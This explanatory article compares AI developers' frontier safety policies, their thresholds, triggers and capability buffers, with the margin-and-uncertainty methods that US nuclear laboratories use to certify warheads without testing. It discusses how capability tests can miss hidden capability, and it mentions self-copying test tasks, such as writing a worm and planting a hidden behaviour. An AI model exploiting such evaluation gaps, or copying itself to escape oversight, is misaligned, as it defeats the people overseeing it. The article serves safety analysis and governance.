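# Safety margins between measured AI capabilities and danger thresholds

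## What a safety margin for an AI model has to cover

A safety margin for an AI model is the gap between what the model can do and the level of ability at which it could help cause a catastrophe. The companies that build the most capable models try to track that gap under policies they write and publish themselves. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one.

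The policies cover a short list of very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three ways a model might contribute to such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the acceleration of AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar list and adds the large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour.

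### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could do, or help a person do, some of the work that leads to one of these harms. For biological weapons, OpenAI's 2025 tests used questions written by experts in the field and covered five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Some questions dealt with laboratory troubleshooting. Testers also checked whether the model could use outside tools, for instance to order materials online.

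The key measure in such a test is uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with the model than with other available resources. Uplift depends on which other resources are included in the comparison. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world that has no generative AI. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), most developers compare a new model with AI models already in circulation. With that baseline, every new model can appear to add little uplift, even if the total increase over successive models is large.

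The score also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time that testers use to bring out what a model can do. OpenAI runs its tests at the strongest settings, with the best supporting software it has, on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request. It still treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because users may later find methods that its testers did not have.

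Refusals are one of the safeguards, the measures that limit harm from a capable model, so testers want a version that doesn't refuse. Other safeguards include monitoring users, limiting access, and protecting the model from theft. A developer with a weak model can do without most of them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this reasoning the "inability argument": the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to. Google DeepMind applies the argument by counting the risk as acceptable for further development and release if its assessment finds a model below all the levels in its framework. A mistaken measurement can therefore lead a developer to put a dangerous model into use without the safeguards it needs.

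### Why developers test early

Safeguards take time to build. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues for setting thresholds before development starts, partly because defences against biological or advanced cyber risks may need significant resources and lead time. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models at its highest level of concern, so testing such a model just before release would be too late.

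The harms are also hard to reverse. OpenAI tracks only capabilities whose harm would be immediate or could not feasibly be repaired. Some steps that lead to harm can't be undone either. If someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, the thief may be able to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

Safety margins are easier to set in other branches of engineering. The usual safety factor is the load at which a structure fails divided by the largest load it should ever carry, so a beam that breaks at 30 tonnes and should carry at most 10 has a factor of three. Engineers can rely on this figure because they have loaded samples of the material to breaking point.

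Engineers can load a beam until it breaks to find its strength, but nobody can safely test a model this way, because the equivalent of the break is a real attack. The absence of an attack also reveals little. A model could be above the dangerous level for months before anyone with both the motive and the means used it for an attack, and its record until then would look the same as a harmless model's. Developers therefore have to estimate the dangerous level from below, using partial tasks, simulations and expert judgement.

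### The danger threshold, the declared threshold and the trigger

Three levels are easy to confuse, and cyberattacks give an example of each. The first is the danger threshold, the true level of capability at which a model could cause a given serious harm. For cyberattacks, one such threshold is the level of skill at which a model would let a small group shut down hospitals or power grids on a scale that meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The threshold is usually unknown, and it also depends on factors outside the model, such as how quickly defenders repair their software and how skilled the attackers already are.

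A declared threshold is the level at which a policy or rule requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattacks, "Critical", if it can use tools to find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human guidance. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a broad instruction. OpenAI first placed one of its models at this level in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026.

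A trigger is a test result, set below the declared threshold, at which a developer must act or investigate. Suppose a developer tests models on a hundred simulated break-ins and believes that a model at the declared threshold would complete 80 of them. The developer might set the trigger at 40. A model that completes 45 has not reached the declared threshold, but the developer has to look more closely and start preparing safeguards.

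Google DeepMind (2024) built its first framework around this idea, with "early warning" tests frequent enough to give notice before a model reached a declared threshold. The 2026 version uses an "alert threshold", which is meant to be triggered if a model might reach the declared threshold before the next full assessment. Staff, with outside experts where needed, then judge how close the model is and draw up a response. If they judge that the model is still far from the declared threshold and its risks are acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold. This is sensible when the original alert threshold was badly placed, but it also leaves the company free to move the threshold after a model has reached it. OpenAI's "indicative thresholds", by contrast, are scores at which a model may already have reached the declared threshold, so they do not by themselves provide advance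 warning.

It is often hard to tell how close a declared threshold is to the danger threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* points out that developers often don't specify whether they assume the model's user is a novice or an expert. That difference can determine whether the same model is harmless or dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds no explicit link between OpenAI's capability thresholds and the company's own definition of severe harm. Google DeepMind does link its cyber threshold to severe harm, defining it as enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". But that definition nearly restates the danger threshold, and a tester cannot tell from a score whether a model has reached it. OpenAI's description is easier to test against, but it may put the threshold in the wrong place.

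A company can also change its declared thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework. Such a revision could move a declared threshold in a day without changing the danger threshold.

These lines are all drawn in terms of capability, although the worry is harm. Koessler and colleagues (2024) give a practical reason in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which is that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. Aviation regulators can set a permitted rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum notes that AI developers have no comparable data.

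### The basic sum

The margin is the distance between a system's estimated state and the threshold at which it fails or becomes dangerous. For an AI model, a test score well below the danger threshold is not enough, because other quantities eat into the distance. Write *M* for the capability that the test measured, *H* for capability that the model had on the day and the test missed, and *G* for growth before the next assessment. *T* is the best estimate of the danger threshold, and *E* is an allowance for error in that estimate. The model stays on the safe side if

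*M* + *H* + *G* + *E* < *T*

or, with the terms moved around, if *T* − *M* − *H* − *G* is larger than *E*.

Without a clear boundary between *H* and *G*, a developer will count the same capability twice or leave it out. *H* covers what a capable user could have gotten the model to do on the day of the test. *G* covers later gains, including those from better ways of using the same model and from newer versions of it. Google DeepMind runs lighter checks on later versions and repeats the full assessment only if it finds meaningful new capability that could undermine its earlier case for accepting the risk. *G* therefore also has to cover gains that don't trigger a full assessment. It should extend past the date of the next test, until the developer has the results and working safeguards are in place.

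*E* includes more than statistical error. A developer that uses its declared threshold in the calculation instead of *T*, the danger threshold, must also allow for the gap between the two. If the declared threshold is higher than the danger threshold, a model can pass every check in the policy and still be dangerous.

### Why the sum is in doublings

The sum needs a common scale. Test scores are a poor choice because a rise from 40 to 50 percent on one test has no fixed relation to the same rise on another. Two other scales are common. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. A time horizon is the length of the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Changes on both scales are naturally expressed as multiples, such as twice the computation or tasks three times as long.

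Factors combine by multiplication. If better elicitation is worth a factor of two and growth over the next few months is worth a factor of three, together they are worth a factor of six. If a developer converts every quantity to doublings, by taking its base-two logarithm, the whole calculation becomes addition and subtraction. A factor of two is one doubling, a factor of eight is three, and a factor of about 2.8 is one and a half.

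Suppose a test places a model three doublings below the estimated danger threshold (every number in this example is invented). The test underestimated the model's capability by one doubling, and the developer expects one and a half doublings of growth before it next assesses the model.

| | Doublings | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Measured distance to the estimated danger threshold | 3 | 8 |
| Hidden capability | −1 | divide by 2 |
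| Growth before the next assessment | −1.5 | divide by about 2.8 |
| Left for error in the threshold | 0.5 | about 1.4 |

The model's real allowance for growth is a factor of 1.4, although it first appeared to be a factor of eight. If the true danger threshold is about 30 percent below the estimate, the model has no room to grow.

Small changes in the inputs have a large effect on the margin. If two doublings are hidden instead of one, the margin is minus 0.5 doublings, and the model passes the danger threshold before the next test. With the original figures, and growth of one and a half doublings over six months, half a doubling remains. Growth at the same rate uses that up if the developer needs two more months to get its safeguards working. Testing every three months would halve the growth term and leave 1.25 doublings before counting that delay. Google DeepMind may test more often or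 move its alert thresholds if progress speeds up so much that its safety buffer is no longer adequate.

A buffer is a margin that a policy fixes in advance, such as a factor of computing power, and developers can use the sum to choose its size. A developer that expects one doubling of hidden capability and one and a half of growth, and wants one more for error in the threshold, needs a buffer of three and a half doublings, which puts its trigger at about one eleventh of the estimated danger threshold. The model in the example, at one eighth, would already have passed that trigger. European rules for the largest models define their own safety margin, with much the same components.

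This simple arithmetic rests on assumptions that may be wrong. Adding *H* to *G* works only if good elicitation multiplies the ability of weak and strong models by the same factor. If stronger models gain more from it, *H* grows with the model and the sum will be too low. Training computation, the scale used here, is also an imperfect proxy for danger, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, since a smaller model may have harmful capabilities that a larger one lacks. A model can also be far from the danger threshold in biology but close to it in cyberattacks, so a developer needs a separate sum for each harm.

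The US nuclear weapons laboratories use a similar calculation, called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), because they are not allowed to carry out full tests of their warheads. But a warhead must stay above the threshold at which it works, while a model must stay below the threshold at which it becomes dangerous. Underestimating a warhead's performance therefore errs on the side of caution, whereas underestimating a model's capabilities overstates its safety margin.

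## How nuclear weapons laboratories quantify margins without testing

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. Until then, designers had used the tests to find out whether a warhead worked and to train their successors. Three government laboratories now have to vouch for the warheads without setting one off. Los Alamos and Livermore are responsible for the nuclear parts, and Sandia for the parts that control, arm and fire the weapon.

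### Why the laboratories needed a method

According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, designers generally planned for warheads to last about 20 years, but many were close to 30 years old by 2006. Warheads change in storage as their materials age, and the changes can be unexpected. Replacement parts may also differ slightly from the originals, because workers made each weapon more or less by hand and some of the production lines no longer exist.

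Engineers can test many of a warhead's parts separately, but not its entire nuclear explosive package. In this package, a primary stage explodes first, and its energy drives a secondary stage that releases much more energy. Parts of this process happen only in a nuclear explosion, so no laboratory experiment can fully reproduce them.

The old nuclear tests help less than their number suggests. The United States carried out about 1,000 before the moratorium, but most measured only broad results such as the yield, the total energy released. There were also too few for a purely statistical case. In *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship*, a Livermore guide for newcomers, Raboin (2013) calculates that showing from tests alone that a component is 99.9 percent reliable, at a 90 percent confidence level, takes 2,301 tests without a failure. That is roughly twice as many nuclear tests as the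 country has conducted on all its designs combined.

Congress and the President set up a research programme in 1993 to maintain the stockpile without testing, but it lacked direction at first. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) reviewed the method in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* for JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government. They recall that many outsiders saw the laboratories' early research as "a giant sandbox" with little connection to problems in actual weapons. Some people wanted to resume testing. Others wanted to rebuild each weapon exactly as before, but this proved impossible, partly for environmental reasons.

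Since 1995 the laboratories' directors have had to report each year on the safety and reliability of every type of weapon and say whether the country needs another underground test. The National Research Council's *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* describes the chain of reporting. The directors write to the Secretary of Energy, while a separate group of advisers reports through the military to the Secretary of Defense. The two secretaries then write to the President.

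Quantification of margins and uncertainties gave the laboratories a common way to support those letters. Livermore first used it around 2000 to certify the refurbished W87 missile warhead, and in 2001 Livermore and Los Alamos began turning it into a shared method. In 2003 the heads of their weapons programmes set out the main rule in a white paper, which said that the margin for every critical factor must "significantly" exceed the uncertainty. GAO pointed out that the paper did not define "significantly".

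### Cliffs and gates

Engineers already had a standard way of dealing with errors. If an output *R* depends on an input *x*, a small error δ*x* in the input causes an error in the output of about

δ*R* = (∂*R*/∂*x*) δ*x*

where ∂*R*/∂*x* is the slope, the rate at which *R* changes with *x*. This works well as long as the slope stays roughly constant over the range of the error.

Eardley and colleagues use a petrol engine to show why a margin can't always be estimated from the slope at the normal operating point. A strong enough spark ignites the fuel, and a stronger one barely changes the energy released. If the spark is too weak, the fuel doesn't burn. Between the two, the energy released rises so steeply with the energy of the spark that the slope at a normal spark can't be used to find where ignition fails. Near that point, the result may also depend heavily on the temperature, the fuel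 mixture or even chance.

This narrow range is the cliff. An engineer gives it a definite position by choosing the smallest acceptable output, *R*min, and finding the spark energy, *x*th, that just produces it. This threshold depends partly on the engineer's choice of *R*min, but if the cliff is steep, changing *R*min moves it very little.

JASON calls the whole ignition process a gate because what matters is whether the spark ignites the fuel. Once the fuel is burning, the energy released hardly depends on how strong the spark was. An analyst can therefore break a nuclear explosion into a series of gates and study each one separately. At one gate in a warhead, the primary's yield must be high enough to drive the secondary.

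Assessing each stage separately is not always safe, because a stage that only just passes its gate may leave the next with a weaker start. Eardley and colleagues suggest that analysts may sometimes need to track the physical values through the whole explosion, and concede that doing so "negates the idea of a gate".

### The calculation step by step

In Raboin's process, analysts start listing failure modes by dividing what the weapon must do into about 100 functions. Up to 500 characteristics, such as dimensions and material properties, may affect these functions. Experts search the weapon's history, compare the weapon with similar designs and pick out the failures that are likely or serious enough to study. They can also decide that a function needs no calculation. One of Raboin's examples is a rubber cushion that holds the primary in the centre. Even extreme changes in the rubber would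 have acceptable effects, so the analysts only monitor it.

The variable used to quantify a margin should be measurable and close to the cause of the failure. For a part that may break under a load, Raboin prefers stress to the load itself, because strength is a property of the material and engineers measure it in units of stress.

The choice of quantity used to measure the margin can change the result a great deal. Raboin takes a beam with a weight at its midpoint and describes its failure in two equivalent ways, by bending moment and by stress. With his figures for the beam and the standard formulas, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is about 2.5 for the bending moment and 3.5 for the stress. If the errors follow a normal distribution, those ratios mean roughly one failure in 150 and one in 4,000, respectively.

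Experiments alone are sometimes enough to find the "cliff", the point at which a component fails. The National Research Council, which evaluated the method at Congress's request, gives the example of a detonator that needs 100 volts to fire. Engineers can test many detonators and find that the required voltage varies by no more than 5 volts.

The cliffs of the nuclear package are much harder to find. The laboratories depend on computer simulations, which they check against old tests, but only a few of those tests took place near a threshold. The simulations also contain four adjustable "knobs" that stand in for physics scientists don't fully understand. Users set them to match data from past explosions. According to Eardley and colleagues, a simulation that starts to behave chaotically is a useful sign of a nearby cliff.

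Analysts use production records, measurements and simulations to estimate the **normal value**, which the variable takes when the weapon works as designed. Raboin insists that the estimate assume the worst conditions the weapon must tolerate, however rare. For many failure modes that means an old weapon at a low temperature, and "old and cold" has become a stock phrase at Livermore.

Both the normal value and the threshold could be wrong, so each needs its own uncertainty estimate. Materials typically contribute 5 to 10 percent. Manufacturing is usually the largest source, and others include measurement errors, random physical processes and faults in the computer models. If the sources are independent, Raboin squares their uncertainties, adds the squares and takes the square root. This gives a smaller total than simple addition because independent errors are unlikely to all be at their worst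 at once.

Analysts also need to know whether an uncertainty comes from real differences between weapons or from their own ignorance. The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology* explains why with a hypothetical device that has a 90 percent chance of working. If the uncertainty comes from loose manufacturing, one device in ten fails, and using two raises the chance that at least one works to 99 percent. If it comes from poor knowledge of a material, there is a 90 percent chance that all the devices work and a 10 percent chance that none do, so using a second device doesn't help.

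Laboratories calculate the ratio of a part's margin to the uncertainty. If the ratio is too low, they can redesign the part to increase the margin or do more research to reduce the uncertainty. In Raboin's experience, ratios for old weapons have mostly improved because scientists learned more, and ratios for refurbished ones because engineers built in more margin. But redesigning a weapon can add uncertainty if the new design is further from anything the country has tested. Eardley and colleagues therefore want the laboratories to study margins and uncertainties together.

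### Two definitions of the margin

The method has no single formula. Eardley and colleagues define the margin as

*M* = *x*0 − *U* − *x*th

where *x*0 is the normal spark energy, *U* is the uncertainty and *x*th is the threshold. They subtract the uncertainty before they call anything a margin. If *U* is an absolute limit on how far the spark can fall below normal, then any margin above zero is enough. If *U* is only a typical error, the margin has to be some multiple of it, and they use the ratio *M*/*U* to express how many times larger it is.

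Raboin measures the margin as the full distance between the average normal value and the average threshold. He then divides it by the combined uncertainty to get the confidence factor:

confidence factor = (μN − μT) / √(σN² + σT²)

Here μN and μT are the averages of the normal value and the threshold, and σN and σT are their standard deviations, a measure of typical spread. In his example the normal value averages 8, the threshold averages 3 and both have a standard deviation of 1. The margin is 5, the combined uncertainty is √2, or about 1.41, and the confidence factor is

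(8 − 3) / √2 = 3.54

For a normal distribution, this means about one failure in 5,000. Raboin counts a confidence factor above 3 as high confidence. He recommends a more detailed study when the factor is below 2, because better estimates could lower it to less than 1.

The two definitions give different meanings to the same ratio. Under the JASON definition, which subtracts one uncertainty before calculating the ratio, a ratio of 2 puts the normal value three uncertainties above the threshold. Under Raboin's definition, it puts the normal value only two above. If *U* is the standard deviation of a normal distribution, the chance of success is about 99.9 percent (one failure in about 740) under the JASON definition and about 97.7 percent (one in 44) under Raboin's. With the same *U*, Raboin's ratio is always exactly one higher, so his 3.54 would be 2.54 under the JASON definition.

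The detonator shows how much this matters. Its firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10, and the detonator needs 100 volts, give or take 5. Like Raboin, the National Research Council uses the full 50-volt difference as the margin, but it adds the two uncertainties. The table applies all three sets of rules to the same device.

| Rules | Margin | Uncertainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eardley and colleagues, with uncertainties added | 50 − 15 = 35 V | 10 + 5 = 15 V | 2.3 |
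| National Research Council | 50 V | 10 + 5 = 15 V | 3.3 |
| Raboin | 50 V | √(10² + 5²) = 11.2 V | 4.5 |

The last row is only an illustration, because Raboin uses standard deviations and the detonator figures are limits. If they are limits, the device always works, since the lowest supply of 140 volts is well above the highest requirement of 105 volts, but none of the three ratios shows this.

The size of *U* is also ambiguous. The National Research Council found that the laboratories had not agreed whether it stood for one standard deviation or two. Under Raboin's formula, a ratio of 2 means a 97.7 percent chance of success if *U* is one standard deviation and about 99.997 percent if it is two.

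Even the graph that usually accompanies the method can mislead. It shows one curve for the threshold and one for the normal value, and Raboin describes the area where they overlap as the probability of failure. In his example, the overlap is about 1.2 percent, roughly sixty times the failure rate his formula gives. The National Research Council warned about this kind of reading because it saw no obvious relation between the overlap of two distributions and the confidence that a weapon will pass a gate.

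### Why long tails need much larger margins

All these percentages assume a normal distribution, in which large errors are extremely rare. Eardley and colleagues point out that the ratio must be far above 1 for a distribution with long tails, where extreme values are more common. Their example is the Lorentzian, a bell-shaped curve that falls away slowly on both sides.

A Lorentzian has no standard deviation, so *U* here is the distance from the centre to the point where the curve falls to half its peak height. A JASON ratio of 2 then gives about a 10 percent chance of failure, compared with 0.13 percent for the normal distribution. Reducing the chance to 0.13 percent would require a ratio of about 235.

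Few real quantities follow a Lorentzian exactly, but long tails represent the chance that something is "broken", as Eardley and colleagues put it. A good spark plug's energy varies a little around its normal value, whereas a cracked plug may produce no spark. Measuring a hundred good plugs does not help estimate how often plugs crack.

*Toward a More Rigorous Application of Margins and Uncertainties* (Diegert, Klenke and colleagues, 2007) describes Sandia's experience with the non-nuclear parts of weapons. The original designers had left such large margins that tests of stockpiled weapons almost never found a failure caused by too little margin. Failures usually came from mistakes in production and assembly. Livermore sometimes accounts for such defects by multiplying the reliability it calculates from the confidence factor by the share of parts that are not duds, which it estimates from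 tests. When the confidence factor is above 4, the result depends almost entirely on the dud rate, so a larger design margin hardly improves it.

Aircraft builders have made such tails very small through cautious engineering, long experience and backup systems. For the nuclear parts of a warhead, there are too few data to establish the shape of the curve, so analysts estimate it from simulations and expert judgement. Raboin uses a normal distribution "for convenience" and advises against spending much effort on the exact shape of the tails. He recommends overestimating the uncertainty and building in a large margin instead. This is reasonable as a design rule, but when a calculated reliability has many nines, most of them come from the assumed curve.

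Even without long tails, the result is sensitive to the uncertainty estimates. Raboin shows that raising the uncertainty in the threshold by 10 percent and the uncertainty in the normal value by 20 percent cuts the confidence factor by 13 percent. In his example, the factor would drop from 3.54 to about 3.07, making failure about five times as likely.

### What outside reviewers found

In 2004, a council of scientists advising the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratories, conducted the earliest outside review of the method. According to GAO, the council supported the method but had seen no evidence of a way, "even in principle", to combine the separate margins into an overall probability that a warhead would work. Livermore and Los Alamos replied that they did not try to calculate one, but checked that the margin for each critical factor exceeded its uncertainty.

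That answer avoids false precision, but without a probability for each gate, nobody can calculate the chance that the whole weapon works. A weapon with fifty gates, each with a 99.9 percent chance of success, would work only about 95 percent of the time if the gates were independent, and the laboratories could not say how independent they were.

In their 2005 JASON review, Eardley and colleagues found the method "highly promising" but unfinished. They heard conflicting accounts of it inside the laboratories, where some scientists considered statistics fundamental to the method and others did not. Some designers feared that it would displace expert judgement. The reviewers asked the two laboratories to write an authoritative definition and to use the same procedure for all weapons to identify every failure mode and gate.

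For most of the failure modes in the weapons examined, the ratio of margin to uncertainty was between 2 and 10. One component had an unsatisfactory ratio, and engineers changed the design to raise it, accepting a small reduction elsewhere. This is probably the best evidence that the method is useful as a management tool, since it directed money and effort to a specific weak point. It is weaker evidence that the ratios were correct, because nobody could explode the weapon to check.

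In 2006 GAO found that the laboratories still applied the method differently. Livermore calculated a single ratio for an important failure mode of the W80, a cruise missile warhead. Los Alamos preferred not to for the W76, a submarine missile warhead, partly because it worried that the Defense Department would think the method more formal than it was. The two laboratories also combined uncertainties differently, and Livermore acknowledged that its approach had limited scientific support. Sandia said the other two had left it out of the method's development.

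Officials defended some of these differences. The country has two nuclear design laboratories partly so that each can check the other, and an answer is more convincing if two approaches produce it independently. But such checks require comparable answers, and a ratio from one laboratory did not necessarily mean the same as a ratio from the other. GAO made five recommendations, including one for an agreed technical approach. It also criticised the agency's management. The agency had declared the method 10 percent complete at the end of 2004, but its officials could not show how they had measured that. The agency accepted that it had to manage the work better, but said GAO gave it too little credit for what the laboratories had already achieved.

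The National Research Council was more favourable in its 2008–2009 evaluation, calling the method "a sound and valuable framework" and urging the laboratories to use it more. At Los Alamos, the method had led to two design changes that should give the W88, another submarine missile warhead, more margin in its primary. It had also helped close a nine-year investigation.

The council nevertheless found that the list of gates was incomplete, as were the margins and uncertainties for each. In the 2007 annual assessment, the laboratories had explicitly applied the method only to the performance measure they thought most important for each warhead, which was the primary's yield compared with the minimum the secondary needs. A Sandia representative told the council that the laboratory was "one percent QMU-ized". So six years after the common method began, most of the yearly judgement still rested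 on older methods and designers' experience.

Congress also wanted to know whether the method could certify a new type of warhead without a nuclear test. The National Research Council thought the method could in principle, once it was more mature, if the new design was close enough to designs the country had already tested. The laboratories did not yet have a good way to measure closeness, and the council asked them to look for one.

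### The limits that practitioners admit

People who use the method openly acknowledge its weak points, including uncertainty about where the cliffs are. Raboin writes that the original designers could specify an acceptable weapon but could rarely quantify the point at which it would fail. They had good reason not to look for that point, since their job was to build weapons that stayed well away from it. Their successors have to estimate where the cliffs are from simulations and from tests that mostly did not explore conditions near them.

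Uncertainty is harder to estimate than margin, according to both Raboin and JASON. The simulations omit some physical processes and represent others only crudely, and even the best computers of the time could not run the most detailed models accurately. The National Research Council also noticed a circularity. Scientists find out how much an unknown input matters by varying it in the same simulation whose accuracy is in doubt.

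Experts use their judgement to decide which failure modes to study, how wide the uncertainties are and what ratio is high enough. In *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, a paper on Sandia's approach, Pilch, Trucano and Helton (2006) object to applying the method mechanically to produce numbers. A ratio alone does not show how the analyst estimated the uncertainty, including how much of it comes from differences between weapons and how much from lack of knowledge. They want decision-makers to see that reasoning and to treat the ratios as one input among several.

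Eardley and colleagues proposed measuring the experts' own reliability by counting how many of the nearly 1,200 US nuclear tests had surprised their planners. They guessed about 24, or 2 percent, based on informal conversations at the laboratories. That is a hundred times the failure rate implied by a confidence factor of 3.54. The comparison is rough, because some tests deliberately explored the unknown and designers have studied the current weapons more carefully than earlier ones. Still, the calculated rate holds only if the analysis is right, and the record suggests that experts were wrong more often than that rate implies.

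Raboin also lists unknown unknowns among the uncertainties and adds an allowance for them to the total. Such an allowance may cover a bad estimate or an unnoticed source of error. It offers little protection against a failure mode that nobody thought of, because each calculation deals with one particular failure, and an overlooked failure has no calculation to add the allowance to. Raboin considers overlooked failure modes the most serious kind of unknown unknown.

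JASON had less patience with talk of unknown unknowns. It thought designers already understood almost everything important about the weapons, at least qualitatively, and that people who invoked unknown unknowns were in effect arguing against anything short of new tests. It worried more that older designers would retire without passing on what they knew. JASON's confidence is easier to accept for a design with a history of successful tests than for one that has acquired many new parts since it was tested.

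The military still expects a reliability figure for each complete weapon, which Sandia calculates from the reliabilities of the parts. Sandia has enough test data to calculate the reliability of the non-nuclear electrical system, but it has never had enough for the nuclear explosive package, even when the United States still conducted nuclear tests. Raboin explains that in the figure sent to the Defense Department, the reliability of the nuclear package "is asserted to be 1.0".

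## The margins written into company policies and European rules

Unlike the weapons laboratories, which calculate margins for warheads that already exist, an AI developer that writes a buffer into its policy has to choose the size before it trains the model. Of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, only Anthropic has published a figure for its buffer, and it withdrew the figure after 13 months. The European Union has since asked developers of the largest models for a safety margin but lets them choose its size.

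### Anthropic's factor of six

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic's own models were at level 2. Level 3 would start with a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training whenever it lacked the safeguards for the next level.

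A developer could still pass a dangerous capability level by accident. Developers train models in discrete sizes, and a serious test takes time because testers often have to fine-tune the model first. Anthropic therefore planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It aimed for its tests to give early warning, with a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level.

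Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the computation a model would have needed if nobody had improved the training methods. One way to track it is to measure the model's error in predicting text it has not seen, which falls fairly predictably as training computation rises. If a new model reaches an error that the old methods would have reached only with four times the computation, its effective compute has quadrupled, even if the actual computation stayed the same.

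An average error over all kinds of text is a poor guide to one dangerous skill. By version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets closer to the capabilities it feared, such as coding and science. It still called the measurement "an open research question" and said it might replace the unit.

### What the buffer left over

Suppose a model would reach the declared threshold at 600 units of effective compute. A buffer of six puts the trigger at 100. A model at 99 units passes its test, and the next test comes at four times that, or 396 units. The distance left is then

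600 / 396 ≈ 1.5

In doublings, the buffer is 2.58 and the interval uses up 2, which leaves 0.58.

That factor of 1.5 has to cover every other error. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could continue during the tests, and that training alone could use up the difference. If effective compute quadruples in six months, it grows by a factor of 1.5 in under eight weeks. Hidden capability is a bigger problem. If the first test found only half of what the model could do, the model was at 198 units and would be at 792 by the next test, well past the threshold.

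This is the worst case, because a model that crosses the trigger between two tests could be anywhere from 100 to 400 units by the time of the second test. The midpoint in doublings is 200, which leaves a factor of three. But a buffer is meant to cover bad cases, and in the worst case a single doubling of hidden capability is enough to exceed it. Anthropic wrote that it was "not currently possible to truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models". If so, no fixed buffer can guarantee safety, and the factor of six was a judgement about how large the errors were likely to be.

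More frequent tests would have left a larger margin. Anthropic suggested that higher safety levels might need testing after every doubling of effective compute. With the same buffer, that would leave a threefold margin even in the worst case.

Anthropic also had to translate its sixfold buffer in effective compute into a test score. Its test for self-copying had five sample tasks, including writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines and fine-tuning an open model to give it a hidden behaviour. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered the alarm. Anthropic described the 50 percent mark as a conservative choice that implemented the buffer, but gave no evidence that a model at this mark would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. To show that, testers would have to know how scores rise with effective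 compute and what score a dangerous model would get.

Anthropic also used a 50 percent success rate on the same tasks to define level 3 for self-copying, so the trigger and the declared threshold were almost the same score. The lenient pass mark of one success in ten may have left some margin between them, but nobody can tell whether that margin was sixfold or nonexistent.

When an alarm went off and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. If it found that the buffer was larger than a factor of six and the model was not close to the next level, it could write new tests and resume training. If the model was close, training had to wait for the safeguards. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down its weights at once and consider deleting them. The factor of six could loosen the policy as well as tighten it, because Anthropic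 could treat an alarm that left a larger buffer as too cautious.

### Why Anthropic dropped the figure

After a year, Anthropic reported on its website how well it had followed the policy. One round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and had relied on observations and "rough predictions" because it could not predict the buffer confidently with its methods.

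Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale, but conceded that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. This is the best available evidence on whether the buffer ever existed. It suggests that, for at least one type of danger, the factor of six was a goal and nobody had checked whether it was met.

Anthropic removed the figure in version 2.0, in October 2024. According to the changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because the science of testing was not mature enough to predict confidently the precise buffer a model needs. Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but extended the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter deadline had pushed its teams to test often rather than well.

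Under version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic had to fully assess a model if it was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. That meant at least four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no way to convert them into effective compute. Without that conversion, a developer can't add hidden capability, growth and error together, because one is in months and the others are in doublings.

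The new standard required a model to be "sufficiently" far below the declared threshold. Staff had to argue that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold without surprising advances in methods that a moderately resourced group could use. They also had to allow for someone stealing the model and improving it over the following months, although Anthropic noted that such effects are very hard to estimate. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decided whether the distance was sufficient. Like "significantly" in the weapons laboratories' 2003 rule, "sufficiently" did not specify how large the margin had to be.

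Version 2.1 did have one strong protection. If staff could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, the company would treat the model as having crossed it and upgrade its safeguards. The rule was stricter when evidence was poor, like the laboratories' confidence factor, which falls as uncertainty grows, but nobody outside the company could calculate when the rule would apply. If a model was just below the threshold, the officer could also limit further training to less than a fourfold increase in effective compute until the stronger safeguards were in place.

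### From a pause commitment to risk reports

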